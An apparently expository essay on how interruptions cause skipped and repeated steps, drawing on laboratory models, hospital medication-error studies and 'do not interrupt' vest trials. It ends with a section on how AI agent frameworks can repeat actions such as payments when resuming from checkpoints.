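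Repetitions were also the most common error in a task that people complete from beginning to end. In *A memory for goals model of sequence errors* (Trafton, Altmann and Ratwani, 2009), fifteen students filled in orders for ships on a computer form that cleared its entries after each step. Some orders included two 15-second interruptions for mental arithmetic. Students made errors on 9.3% of the actions immediately after an interruption, compared with 0.9% in uninterrupted orders. Repeating the step they had just completed accounted for 63.5% of their errors. The sample was small, and four students made no sequence errors.

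### Models of skipping and repeating

The memory-for-goals model explains why an old goal can come to mind instead of the current one, but explaining sequence errors also requires an account of how people get from what they remember to what they do next. Trafton and colleagues proposed that people form a brief memory of each step as they prepare to perform it. After an interruption, they retrieve the most active of these memories, assume it represents the last step they completed, and perform the next one.

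If the nurse correctly remembers drawing up the dose, she will go on to label the syringe. If random noise makes her memory of dissolving the powder more active than her memory of drawing up the dose, she will draw it up again. An omission can occur if she was already preparing to label the syringe when her colleague called, because when she returns she may mistake the memory of preparing to label it for a memory of labelling it.

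A simulation based on these ideas accounted for 99% of the variation in the distribution of errors on the ship orders. But it could skip only one step at a time, and people sometimes skip more. The 99% figure also comes from a single set of errors made by a small group.

Altmann and Trafton (2015), in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, divided the process into two stages: remembering the last step, then using it to look up the next one. Errors in the first stage tend to produce repetitions. In the second stage, activation spreads forwards along the sequence and weakens with distance, so noise can make a person skip one or more steps.

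In a test of this model, the UNRAVEL screen went blank for one second after about half of the steps. The 150 participants also had longer interruptions, averaging about 20 seconds. In the model, the newest memory fades fastest, so a blank second should have made that memory easier to confuse with the one before it and caused more repetitions. Instead, participants made about 14% fewer sequence errors after a blank second.

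Altmann and Trafton then considered whether attention protects the newest memory from fading while nothing else is happening. A version of their model with complete protection predicted too large a benefit. The data fitted a version with partial protection, equivalent to delaying the decay by about two-thirds of a second. Adding a different parameter to the original model did not fit the data as well, so the improvement was not just due to greater flexibility. But the original model still scored better on a standard statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Altmann and Trafton reply that the criterion is based on the number of parameters, not on what they do. They developed the revised model after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested against a new one.

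Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann (2015), in *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection*, propose an explanation for why repetitions predominate only after interruptions. During uninterrupted work, they suggest, the current step stays in mind and directly prompts the next. Noise in this process can make people skip a step, but they don't need to recall what they did last, so they rarely repeat one. After an interruption they do need to recall it, and they may recall the wrong step.

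The simulation rehearses the last step about every half second during the interruption. If it retrieves an older step at the start of the interruption, each rehearsal strengthens the memory of that wrong step. The simulation accounted for 87% of the variation in data from 300 students whose interruptions averaged 13, 22 or 32 seconds.

People do seem to rehearse, but not always in this way. When Altmann and Trafton asked their 150 participants how they had kept their place, 125 described some form of rehearsal. Of these, 54 had rehearsed the last step, 65 the next step, and 6 both. Someone who rehearses the next step could later mistake it for the last one and skip it. Neither simulation includes this kind of error.

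The layout of the screen can also affect where people resume. In *An Activation-Based Model of Routine Sequence Errors*, Hiatt and Trafton had 43 people buy and sell stocks using a form with two columns of boxes. The correct order ran across each row, but in an earlier version it ran down each column. Repeating the last step was still the most common error, but two-step errors were more common relative to one-step errors than in the earlier version. The boxes directly above and below the last one were two steps away in the new order, so people may have been confusing boxes that were close together on the screen. The earlier memory-for-goals model did not account for what people were looking at, so Hiatt and Trafton added priming from the screen. The two versions came from separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

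### Forgetting the final step

A postcompletion error is the omission of a final step after a person has achieved the main goal, such as leaving the original in a photocopier after taking the copies. In 1997, Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair proposed that the final step can drop out of memory once the main goal is complete. In their experiment, people with low working-memory capacity who also had to remember letters made the error about 75% of the time, compared with about 15% for people with high capacity and no letters to remember.

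Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, tested whether interruptions make people more likely to forget a final step after finishing the main task. Students operated a simulated doughnut machine, setting its five compartments in a fixed order. After seeing a report that the doughnuts were ready, they had to clean the machine before turning to another computer for the next order. On some orders, a 75-second arithmetic task about packing doughnuts interrupted them, either just before the cleaning step or earlier in the procedure.

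The 31 students in the analysis forgot to clean the machine 29.8% of the time when the interruption came just before that step. The rate was 8.9% when the interruption came earlier and 8.6% with no interruption. An earlier interruption does little harm because the student still has other steps to do before cleaning, and the last of these can prompt her to clean the machine.

Interruptions had a similar effect on the order of the other steps. Students went to the wrong compartment or button 22.6% of the time immediately after an interruption and 0.6% of the time without one. The final step was easier to forget even without an interruption, but interruptions raised the error rate by about the same amount for the final step as for the others, 21 or 22 percentage points.

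One kind of omission was no more common after interruptions. Students had to switch on each compartment with a selector before using it, and they forgot to in 3.2% of cases immediately after an interruption and 4.0% without one. Li and colleagues suggest that people remember this step as a fact about the machine rather than as part of the sequence, so losing the prompt from the previous step matters less. However, students made only three such errors immediately after interruptions, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

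Li and colleagues also review possible remedies for postcompletion errors. In one of Byrne's later experiments, a visual cue that appeared just before the final step eliminated the errors, but a static cue earlier in the task had no reliable effect. In another, redesigning the task so that people had to perform that step before reaching the main goal eliminated them. Praise and retraining were no more effective than practice.

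### Practice and differences between people

Altmann and Hambrick found that practice over two sessions of UNRAVEL increased the rate of sequence errors after interruptions. They explain that people work faster with practice, so their memories of recent steps are closer together in time and harder to tell apart. In the World Economic Forum's *Stop interupting experts at work, the results could be fatal* (2017), Altmann suggests that an experienced nurse may therefore remember less accurately whether she has given a dose. Two sessions of a laboratory task are weak evidence about years of nursing, especially because UNRAVEL leaves no visible traces of completed steps, as a nurse's work does, for people to check.

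*The benefits of practice with interruptions is step-specific* describes two studies in which people used a computer system for entering doctors' orders and repeatedly resumed at the same step. They made fewer errors with practice, but the benefit seemed to be limited to that step. This is compatible with the UNRAVEL result if practice strengthens the cues for a particular step without improving the general ability to resume. Interruptions in UNRAVEL fall at unpredictable points, so participants get little practice at resuming from any one point.

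Sequence error rates also varied widely between students in the 2014 experiments, from zero to 18% of steps. In a study of 428 people, Altmann and Hambrick found that performance on UNRAVEL accounted for 18% of the variation in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In unpublished research at a technology company, UNRAVEL performance also predicted managers' ratings of engineers' accuracy and attention to detail, while a standard reasoning test did not.

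Sleep may matter too. In a pilot study of 52 people, sleep deprivation affected errors in keeping one's place, but not simple typing slips during the interruptions.

### Similarity and complexity of the interrupting task

In their 1989 experiments, Gillie and Broadbent found that interruptions with simple arithmetic were not disruptive. They also tried other interruptions, and concluded that an interruption's complexity and its similarity to the primary task could make it disruptive. Later research supports their conclusion about complexity, but the effect of similarity is less straightforward.

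*Effects of Complexity and Similarity of an Interruption Task on Resilience* (2022) tested both factors with an eight-step German version of UNRAVEL. Radović and Manzey interrupted 44 students with memory tasks that were simple or complex and used either verbal or spatial material. Complex interruptions led to slower resumption and more sequence errors. The effect of the material was unclear, so they ran a second experiment with 41 participants and a different pair of interrupting tasks, one verbal and one spatial. The material again made no reliable difference, even though most people keep their place in this kind of task by repeating words to themselves.

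Piątkowski and colleagues found that processing the letter of the last step could reduce errors. In a second experiment, participants carried out one of the primary task's steps during the interruption. They made fewer sequence errors when they returned to the task if that step was the one they had just completed or the one due next than if it was a random step from the sequence.

However, when people performed the next step during the interruption, the errors that remained were most often omissions instead of repetitions. Performing that step early seems to have primed them for the one after it. There were too few errors of each kind for a statistical test, but the same shift appeared in both experiments.

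### Why results differ between tasks

In UNRAVEL, interruptions increased errors but hardly slowed people down. After the longer interruptions, students took 3.04 seconds on the first correct step and 2.73 seconds on later ones. After the shorter interruptions, they showed no delay. Many earlier experiments instead found clear delays but no increase in errors.

One reason may be that, as Altmann and colleagues note, many of the earlier tasks had more informative screens, so people returning to them could take a few extra seconds to work out where they were. In UNRAVEL, looking longer at the screen does not help.

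Competition between memories is another proposed explanation for resumption errors. In a related model, retrieval speed depends on how active the strongest memory is, whether or not it is the right one, while accuracy depends on how much more active the right memory is than the others. Because students perform all seven UNRAVEL steps repeatedly, memories of several steps remain highly active, and a student can retrieve the wrong one without hesitating. Resuming quickly therefore does not show that someone has resumed in the right place.

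Small studies can also miss an increase in errors. Suppose interruptions double an error rate from 2% to 4%, and 12 people are interrupted 20 times each. They would make about ten errors after interruptions and about five in the same number of uninterrupted steps, a difference researchers could easily mistake for chance. A delay is easier to detect because researchers can time every correct step.

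Some interruptions improve performance, as the blank second in UNRAVEL did, probably because it gave people nothing else to think about. Other researchers have found that interruptions can help with simple tasks, and they attribute this to greater alertness or a change of strategy. In 2011, Ariga and Lleras argued that people gradually get used to a monotonous task and pay less attention to it, and that a brief break makes them engage with it again. Such breaks should help most when the work is repetitive and people don't have to keep track of their place in a sequence.

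## Interruptions and errors in hospitals

The UNRAVEL task deliberately hides how far a person has got. On a hospital ward, a nurse can usually look at the syringe, the chart or the patient to see what she has done, and a colleague may notice if she misses something. Laboratory error rates therefore cannot show how often interruptions lead to mistakes in patient care. To find out, researchers have followed nurses and doctors at work and staged interruptions in simulated wards. Most have studied the administration of medicines, the last stage at which anyone can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient.

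### Medication rounds in two Sydney hospitals

Much of the later research builds on *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010). Over 505 hours, observers watched 98 nurses on six wards of two teaching hospitals prepare and give 4,271 drugs to 720 patients. The nurses were volunteers, but the participation rate was 82%.

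An observer shadowed each nurse and used a handheld computer to record every interruption, the details of each drug and the procedures the nurse followed. The researchers counted procedural failures and clinical errors separately. A procedural failure was a breach of the rules for giving drugs safely, such as poor aseptic technique or not checking the patient's identity. A clinical error meant that the patient did not receive the drug as ordered, for example because the dose was wrong. The researchers compared the observer's record with the patient's medication chart after each session (Safety and Health Informatics in Practice, 2011), so the observer did not have to decide on the spot whether a dose was correct.

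Interruptions occurred in 53.1% of drug administrations. Nurses committed at least one procedural failure in 69.6% of administrations with no interruptions and 84.6% of those with three. They made at least one clinical error in 25.3% and 38.9%, respectively. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that, for every interruption a nurse received, procedural failures were 12.1% more frequent and clinical errors 12.7% more frequent. The researchers also rated how much each error could have harmed the patient, and estimated that the risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports a 61% chance of a clinical error when a nurse was interrupted five times while giving one patient's drugs.

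Experienced nurses made clinical errors as often as other nurses but had more procedural failures. The extra failures were not specific to interrupted work, so they do not clearly support Altmann's suggestion that practice makes recent steps harder to tell apart. *Interruptions to intensive care nurses and clinical errors and procedural failures* (Santomauro, Powell and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern and suggests a simpler explanation, which is that nurses who skip a precaution for years without seeing harm learn to keep skipping it.

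### What the association can show

Many of the mistakes in the Sydney study would have happened without any interruption, since seven in ten uninterrupted administrations included a procedural failure. The published counts also suggest that one or two interruptions made little difference to clinical errors. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 507 of the 2,005 uninterrupted administrations (25.3%) and in 560 of the 2,266 interrupted ones (24.7%). The 38.9% rate comes from the roughly 175 administrations with three interruptions. The 12.7% figure is consistent with these counts because it is a statistical model's estimate for the average number of errors per administration. But the raw percentages do not show the steady rise that a figure "per interruption" might suggest.

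Busy conditions could produce both the interruptions and the errors. A nurse with several very ill patients has more people asking for her, more drugs to give and less time to give them. Westbrook and colleagues found that the link between interruptions and clinical errors did not depend on hospital or nurse characteristics, but workload can change from hour to hour for the same nurse on the same ward. In *Perceived Nursing Interruptions During Medication Administration*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 478 nurses at a Chinese hospital and found a modest correlation (0.31) between the interruptions nurses reported and how demanding they found their work.

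Task length can mislead in a similar way. An intravenous infusion takes longer to prepare than a tablet, so there is more time for an interruption and there are more steps to get wrong. Researchers observed 40 emergency doctors for 210 hours and found that the doctors spent about twice as long on tasks with one interruption as on uninterrupted tasks, not counting the interruption itself. But longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. After correcting for this, the researchers found that the doctors had spent less time than expected on the interrupted tasks, perhaps because they hurried to catch up.

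Errors can also cause interruptions, as when a colleague sees a nurse making a mistake and interrupts to tell her. And even if interruptions caused all the additional errors in Sydney, a nurse who gave a wrong dose did not necessarily lose her place. She may have misread a label, miscalculated, or followed an order that a doctor had since changed. The memory-for-goals model predicts skipped and repeated steps, but the study recorded clinical errors by what reached the patient, not by how the nurse went wrong.

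In a study of prescribing at another Sydney emergency department, observers shadowed 36 physicians for 120 hours, and a pharmacist who did not know when the interruptions had occurred checked 239 medication orders. After adjustment for other factors, physicians made clinical errors, such as choosing an unsuitable drug, at 2.8 times the usual rate when interrupted while prescribing. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.5) because there were only 27 clinical errors. The rate of legal and procedural errors, such as leaving out the units, barely changed. The extra errors seem to have been mainly errors of judgement, unlike those in UNRAVEL. The researchers suggest that deciding on treatment is more demanding than filling in the form correctly.

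However, interruptions do not reliably impair every kind of clinical judgement. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (2022) describes three experiments that found no effect on doctors' diagnoses.

### Whether clinicians return to the task

Whether clinicians return to interrupted tasks is a more direct test of resumption. The 40 emergency doctors did not return to 18.5% of theirs before the observer left. They probably forgot a smaller share than this, because sessions lasted only about 1.6 hours and a doctor might have returned to a task later, delegated it or found that it no longer needed doing. *Time is of the essence* (2017), a study of hospital residents over 61 six-hour periods, recorded 968 interruptions and only 36 tasks that the residents never resumed and completed. Some of those were reasonable to abandon, as when a resident stopped counselling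 a patient to respond to a cardiac arrest.

In a separate study, researchers observed 18 emergency physicians and recorded 231 interruptions. The length of the interruption, the number of patients during the shift, and whether it was day or night all helped predict whether the physician returned to the task. The effect of length is consistent with forgetting, but a physician may also have more reasons to change plans after a long interruption.

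The most detailed evidence comes from *Interruption Management in the Intensive Care Unit* (Grundgeiger, Sanderson and colleagues, 2010), which tested the memory-for-goals model on a working ward. Ten nurses, each caring for one sedated patient, wore eye-tracking glasses during a morning shift. One recording failed, leaving 27 hours from nine nurses. Of the 570 distractions they encountered, only 181 were interruptions, meaning that the nurse stopped one task for another. In 239 cases the nurse just acknowledged the distraction, for example by glancing at an alarm, and in 150 the nurse dealt with it while continuing the original task.

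Nurses resumed all but one of the 181 interrupted tasks. They temporarily forgot five others, which they returned to about ten minutes later on average, after doing something else first. All five interruptions had drawn the nurse away from where she was working.

The resumption lags that Grundgeiger and colleagues could measure averaged 1.07 seconds. They timed each lag from the nurse's last look at the interrupting activity to her first look at the original task, so the average is not directly comparable with laboratory lags that end in an action. Longer interruptions and a change of location lengthened the lag, as the model predicts. Neither extra time before leaving the task nor looking at the task during the interruption shortened it. Finishing a step first helped only with computer records. The six factors that the researchers tested accounted for only 31% of the variation in the lag.

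The nurses often avoided relying on memory. In 34 cases they finished the task before attending to the interruption, and in 31 they kept something from the task in their hands, such as a syringe, a cable or a sheet of test results. A nurse holding a half-prepared syringe does not have to remember that there is a task to resume or which task it is. The nurses placed a deliberate reminder in view only three times, perhaps because interruptions began too abruptly. They also regularly looked through the computer's task list and the places where they usually left equipment.

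The eye-tracking measure could not establish whether people who returned to the right task also resumed at the right step. In a simulated operating theatre, all the anaesthetists who responded immediately to an interruption failed to check a blood product before giving the transfusion. Skipping a check is much closer to the omissions seen in laboratory studies than giving a wrong dose is. Such evidence is rare in clinical research, which more often records whether a mistake happened than where in the procedure the person resumed. The review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (2026) similarly notes that emergency department studies have not consistently measured the mental processes that might explain the effects of interruptions.

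Clinicians have several ways of finding their place after an interruption. In *An experimental study on the impact of clinical interruptions* (2017), researchers interviewed 26 trainees who had practised inserting a catheter into a large vein. Four said they went through the procedure as a mental checklist, and four said they retraced the last few steps. One laid out the equipment to show how far the procedure had got.

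*Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* (2018) explains why retracing can be a sensible compromise. A radiologist who starts a case again loses time but rechecks part of it, while one who continues from a remembered point may miss an area they wrongly believe they have examined. Going back a few steps takes less time than starting again and allows for some error in memory.

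### An experiment in a simulated intensive-care unit

Santomauro and colleagues tested whether interruptions cause errors by controlling how many each nurse received. Seventy intensive-care nurses prepared and gave intravenous drugs to a manikin in three linked scenarios. The researchers assigned the nurses alternately, as they enrolled, to receive either three or twelve interruptions in total. They told the nurses the study was about workflow and communication. The interruptions came in the middle of medication tasks and were hard to refuse. For example, if a nurse did not answer the telephone, an actor playing the team leader came into the room.

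The nurses with twelve interruptions made an average of 2.7 clinical errors, compared with 1.4 for those with three. Their procedural failures averaged 42.5, compared with 35.3. Both groups performed a similar number of tasks correctly, so the nurses with more interruptions had not simply done more work. The nurses were not randomly allocated, but the difference in clinical errors remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience. The experiment is stronger evidence of a causal effect than the Sydney ward study. However, it had no uninterrupted group, so it does not show how much harm a single interruption does.

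The types of failure give less support to the explanation that nurses lost their place. Lapses in aseptic technique, such as not cleaning a connection port for long enough, clearly increased, from 23.7 to 29.6 per nurse. Steps that nurses left out or performed incorrectly, counted as one category, rose only from 3.3 to 3.9, which could be due to chance. Santomauro and colleagues suggest that nurses under pressure shortened precautions they found tedious. A nurse who cleans a port for five seconds instead of fifteen still knows which step she is on.

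One interruption also created a new opportunity for error. While the nurse was giving an anticoagulant, the team leader phoned to say that the patient's blood sugar had fallen sharply, so the nurse had to reduce a separate insulin infusion. The nurses with only three interruptions did not get this call. When the errors that resulted directly from the call were excluded, the other group's average fell from 2.7 errors to 2.2, still reliably more than the 1.4 among nurses with three interruptions. A nurse who forgot the call and left the insulin at its old rate would have committed a stale action.

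### Measures tested in a simulated chemotherapy clinic

In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014) tested measures to help nurses work safely despite interruptions. They built a realistic chemotherapy clinic where actors played patients, relatives and colleagues. Eighteen chemotherapy nurses performed seven tasks with and without interruptions. Five of the tasks contained a planted mistake for the nurse to find. About two months later, another 19 nurses faced equivalent tasks and interruptions after half an hour of training in the new measures.

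The table shows how many nurses made an error in each task. For the first five tasks, an error means failing to notice the planted mistake.

| Task | No interruptions (18 nurses) | Interruptions (same 18 nurses) | Interruptions with the new measures (19 other nurses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the drug name | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Check the dose on the label | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Check the volume in a syringe | 9 | 16 | 11 |
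| Check the volume set in a portable pump | 10 | 17 | 11 |
| Check the patient's identity | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Inject a drug over the prescribed time | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Program a pump and start the infusion | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Interruptions reliably increased errors in four tasks: the two volume checks, the injection and the pump programming. The pump programming task comes closest to testing for resumption errors. Its errors were wrong settings, clamps that nurses forgot to open or close, and infusions they forgot to start. Nobody failed this task without interruptions, and seven of the 18 nurses failed it with them. The measures reliably reduced errors in the same four tasks.

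Prakash and colleagues enclosed the computer station in a transparent booth, where nurses checked drug names, doses and volumes while still able to see and reach their patients. Signs outside warned passers-by that the work inside was critical. Nurses followed a standard sequence in which they collected the drug, went straight to the booth, compared the label with the electronic order and then the paper order, and recorded both checks. A redesigned screen made them complete each check and showed which ones remained.

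For injections, the researchers attached a timer to the pole that held the pump. The timer had a coloured area that shrank as time passed, so the nurse did not have to remember when she had started or calculate the time left. For pump programming, they marked a no-interruption zone around the pole and mounted a light on the pole that came on when a nurse stepped in front of it. They also asked nurses to say the settings aloud, and put up signs reminding them to check the settings, clamps and tubing. Nurses also read the patient's details aloud when checking identity, but this produced no improvement.

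The actors interrupted nurses just as often with the booth and the no-interruption zone in place, so these measures could not have helped by keeping people away. Prakash and colleagues think the redesigned screen prompted nurses to complete unfinished checks, and that the signs prompted them to look at the pump one last time. A display of the remaining checks, like a written note, means the nurse does not have to recall her goal from before the interruption.

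The nurses used the measures in combination, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The comparison also involved small groups tested at different times, and only the second group had the training. The measures may have removed much of the effect of the interruptions, but they did not make the check reliable. Even with them, 11 of 19 nurses missed the wrong volume in the syringe, a rate similar to that of the first group without interruptions.

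### Trials of "do not interrupt" vests

Hospitals have more often tried to prevent interruptions, for example by giving nurses vests printed with a request not to disturb them. In an earlier randomised trial, led by Westbrook and published in 2017, vests and related measures reduced the share of drug administrations with an interruption from 56% to 38%. The share in the control group barely changed, from 59% to 57%. The trial did not measure medication errors.

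*Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with errors as the main outcome, covering 29 units in four French hospitals, 178 nurses and 1,346 patients. The researchers randomly assigned units rather than individual nurses so that colleagues on the same unit would all follow the same practice. Nurses in 14 units wore a blue reflective vest with a message on the back, and the researchers used a poster to ask patients and relatives not to interrupt these nurses unless the need was urgent. Observers recorded each dose, and pharmacists who did not know which group a unit belonged to compared the records with the prescriptions.

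Nurses made errors with 7.09% of doses in the vest group and 6.23% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nurses in the vest group wore the vest for 90% of the observed doses, so refusal to wear it cannot explain the result. Interruptions affected 15.0% of doses in the vest group and 20.8% in the control group, but the gap was even larger before nurses began wearing the vests, when the rates were 13.4% and 23.8%. There is therefore no clear evidence that the vest reduced interruptions, and the trial does not establish whether reducing them would have prevented errors.

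The trial also found no link between interruptions and errors. Its counts for the main observation period give error rates of 6.9% for interrupted doses and 6.5% for the others. Still, 93% of the 29 nurses who completed a survey believed that interruptions cause medication errors. More than half did not find the vest useful, and eight thought it made people interrupt them more often.

A Dutch study that compared wards before and after introducing vests reported 75% fewer interruptions and 66% fewer errors. But it had no control group, and the researchers thought other factors had contributed to the improvement. The most common errors it counted were unchecked identities, wrong times and faulty records, which Berdot and colleagues did not measure.

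### Why fewer interruptions have not reliably meant fewer errors

Some programmes reduce interruptions. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (2025), a systematic review, describes one that lowered the average from 17.3 to 9.1 per medication round. In another trial in the review, nurses used recall cards and checked one another's medication charts at handover, but this did not reliably change how many doses patients missed. Separate rooms for preparing drugs may also help. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* (2025) cites evidence that they reduce interruptions, and reports that about half of the interruptions in its own study occurred in the preparation area. There is less evidence that such measures prevent errors. According to *Working in a minefield* (2021), earlier reviews found very limited evidence, or none, that strategies against interruptions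 reduce medication errors or harm to patients.

One reason is that even a substantial effect would be hard to detect. Suppose interruptions double nurses' error rate from 5% of doses to 10%, and one dose in five is interrupted. Halving the number of interrupted doses would then lower the overall error rate only from 6% to 5.5%. Berdot and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from about 7.5% to 4.1%, so it could easily have missed a change that small.

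Many errors also have other causes. The most common error in the French trial was the wrong dosage form, such as a tablet instead of a capsule, and a nurse can make that mistake without losing her place. Berdot and colleagues took their target of a 45% reduction from an earlier study of barcode scanning. A scanner can catch a wrong drug whether the nurse was interrupted, was tired or received the wrong box from the pharmacy, but a vest can at most reduce the interruptions.

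A vest also cannot prevent every interruption. Nurses in the French survey often blamed interruptions on telephone calls, call buttons and missing supplies. When one source of interruptions becomes less frequent, another may increase. Santomauro and colleagues cite a study in which patients interrupted nurses in vests less often but other nurses interrupted them more.

Fewer errors would not necessarily mean less harm, either. In the French trial, an expert panel judged that most errors had no clinical effect and that none threatened a patient's life. *Distractions and interruptions in the intensive care unit* reports mixed evidence on whether interruptions harm patients.

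### Interruptions that protect patients

Some interruptions carry information that the nurse needs. Santomauro and colleagues point out that every interruption in their simulation could be considered necessary. One was an alarm showing that the patient's blood oxygen had dropped to 70%, and another was the call about low blood sugar. Blocking that call would have left the patient on too much insulin.

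Researchers have counted interruptions far more often than they have counted the mistakes that interruptions prevent. Dong and colleagues cite a Chinese study that recorded 3,424 interruptions in 270 hours of medication work, or 12.7 per hour, but that total does not distinguish warnings from casual questions. The sources of interruptions give some indication of their purpose. In the study by Grundgeiger and colleagues, equipment produced half of the interruptions, mostly through alarms, and staff produced nearly all the rest. In two of the 181 cases, the interruption changed the situation so that the nurse no longer needed to resume the original task, but this is a count of changed plans rather than prevented errors.

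Observing only the person who is interrupted can also hide the benefit of an interruption. If a nurse stops preparing an antibiotic to answer a colleague's question about another patient's dose, an observer will record the interruption and any mistake she makes afterwards, but probably not the mistake that her answer prevented.

Santomauro and colleagues recommend reducing interruptions that add risk without helping anyone, and making necessary ones safer with aids such as timers and visual cues. A general request for silence can discourage people who have good reason to interrupt. Berdot and colleagues cite a study in which surgical patients said that nurses' red "do not interrupt" tabards made them reluctant to speak up, even about urgent matters.

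## Restarting an AI agent without repeating its actions

An AI agent that restarts after a pause relies on what its harness saved, possibly before the agent's last action. If that action was paying a supplier, the agent can pay again, and its record will show only one payment.

### What the harness saves and what it runs again

In LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, developers write an agent as a set of nodes, which are blocks of code that call the model, use a tool or ask a person for approval. According to *Checkpointers*, published by LangGraph's maker, LangChain, the harness saves a checkpoint each time a node, or a group of nodes running in parallel, finishes. The checkpoint holds the agent's working data, such as the conversation so far, along with the names of the nodes due to run next and any unanswered requests for approval.

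When code inside a node requests approval, the harness saves the state and stops, and it can wait indefinitely. Once the answer arrives, the harness loads the latest checkpoint and passes the answer to the code that requested it. LangChain explains that the harness does this by restarting the whole node from its beginning, so any code before the request runs again.

Frameworks differ in how much they repeat. TanStack's *Replay and Resume* describes a system that starts the program from the top every time but skips the steps that a log lists as finished. LangGraph has a similar option, and LangChain's *Durable execution* advises wrapping each payment or file change in its own task so that the harness can fetch the saved result instead of repeating the action. LlamaIndex Workflows does not rerun completed steps, but it does rerun a step that was interrupted partway through. LlamaIndex's *Writing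 durable workflows* gives the example of a job that processes 100 items, eight at a time, and crashes after 60. On restart, it may process up to eight items twice. LlamaIndex describes this as wasted computing rather than wrong output, which is true of data lookups but not of payments.

The person who stops an agent from outside may also affect which actions it repeats. In Eino, a framework documented in CloudWeGo's *Interrupt & CheckPoint使用手册*, a stop command normally waits for the current tasks to finish. The caller can set a time limit. If tasks are still unfinished when it expires, the harness forces a stop and reruns them when the agent resumes.

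### How one payment becomes two

Suppose a node in LangGraph pays a supplier £500 and then asks a manager whether to email a receipt.

1. The harness saves a checkpoint that lists this node as the next to run.
2. The node starts, and the bank accepts a payment of £500.
3. The node asks the manager about the receipt, and the harness stops it. Because the node has not finished, the checkpoint contains no record of the payment.
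4. The manager answers. The harness loads the checkpoint and runs the node from the beginning.
5. The bank accepts a second payment of £500.

LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the request for approval or in a separate node. It also tells them to re-read prices, stock and policies after a long pause, to help keep the agent from acting on outdated information. Splitting nodes can be inconvenient, as one developer complains in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, and a restart can still repeat a payment if the program crashes after the bank accepts it but before the node finishes.

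The second payment in this example is a harness error, because the harness repeated the code without calling the model. It would be a model error if the model had decided to pay again, for example because it received an error message and did not check whether the first payment had gone through. The two can also combine if the repeated node includes a call to the model, which may choose a different amount the second time. A model may also choose badly because the harness gave it an incomplete history, for instance after compaction removed an instruction.

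Comparing the model's requests with the bank's records helps identify the cause of a repeated payment. If the model made one request but the bank recorded two payments, the cause is probably the harness or the network. If the model made two requests, the cause is probably its own decision or the information it based that decision on. Better instructions to the model cannot prevent repetitions caused by the harness or the network.

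### Tests of five frameworks

Khan, an independent researcher, drew up a contract for resuming and tested five frameworks against it in July 2026. Most of the tests used fixed code in place of a language model, so a model could not have caused the failures. Khan also kept a separate record of every side effect, in case a framework's own records were wrong. The contract has six main requirements:

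| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last saved state instead of starting again from the original values |
| Effect exactly-once | Each action happens at most once, however often the run stops and restarts |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately reopens an earlier decision and gives a new answer, the run follows the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects malformed data instead of saving it |
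| Consume-once | A request for approval accepts one answer, and a stray duplicate has no effect |
| Recovery determinism | Two restarts from identical saved records skip and repeat the same steps |

A framework that never resumed anything could satisfy all six, so Khan also required that runs eventually finish.

When Khan killed the process while it was waiting for a person to answer, all three frameworks that support such a wait kept the request and then carried out the approved action only once.

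LangGraph did not repeat completed tasks after an ordinary pause, but after a crash it repeated a completed task whose result it had already saved. LangChain tells users in its documentation that successful nodes will not run again. In a test with five save operations, Khan killed the process after each save in turn. LangGraph repeated completed work every time except after the last save, when the run had already finished.

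CrewAI's *Checkpointing* says users can resume "without re-running completed work". In Khan's test of CrewAI, the first of two steps finished, the second crashed, and the restart ran both. The total in CrewAI's saved state was still correct because the framework had rebuilt it from the original values. Only Khan's separate record showed the extra action. If the first step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice, and the saved state would not have shown it.

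After a crash in the middle of a step, Pydantic-graph could not load its own saved file, so it repeated nothing but could not continue. LlamaIndex Workflows passed every test Khan ran when the task put the request and the response in separate steps. Its alternative method repeats the code before the request, as LlamaIndex warns. The fifth framework, AutoGen AgentChat, loaded the same saved state twice without repeating any side effects, though Khan could test it on only some of the requirements.

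Khan proposed the contract and the frameworks' developers never agreed to it, so Khan recorded a violation only where a framework contradicted its own documentation or silently saved corrupt data. The crash results may be out of date, because Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.9 and the framework had reached version 1.2.24 by 20 November (LangChain, *langgraph 1.2.24*, 2026). However, LangChain's current documentation still describes restarting the whole node after an interrupt.

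### Two answers to the same request

LangGraph ignored a duplicate answer that arrived after the run had finished. But when two processes answered the same request at almost the same time, both carried out the approved action in all ten trials. With sixteen processes, the action happened sixteen times. Something similar could happen if a manager clicks "approve" twice and different servers handle the clicks.

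The risk of repeating the action lasts about as long as the approved step takes to run, because LangGraph does not securely record that it has used an answer until the step ends. Khan's first repair checked for a duplicate when LangGraph saved the answer, so the losing process received an error only after it had acted. The second repair made each process claim the request in a shared database before running any code, and the action then happened once in every trial.

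In the forum thread *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, the user bharatnpti reported that a storage system could pass all of LangGraph's own tests while letting two processes write to the same run. A reply confirmed that the tests use only one process at a time. A simple precaution is to make sure the old run has stopped before starting another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs its tests with software that will not resume a run that is still active or whose status it cannot confirm.

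### An edited decision that had no effect

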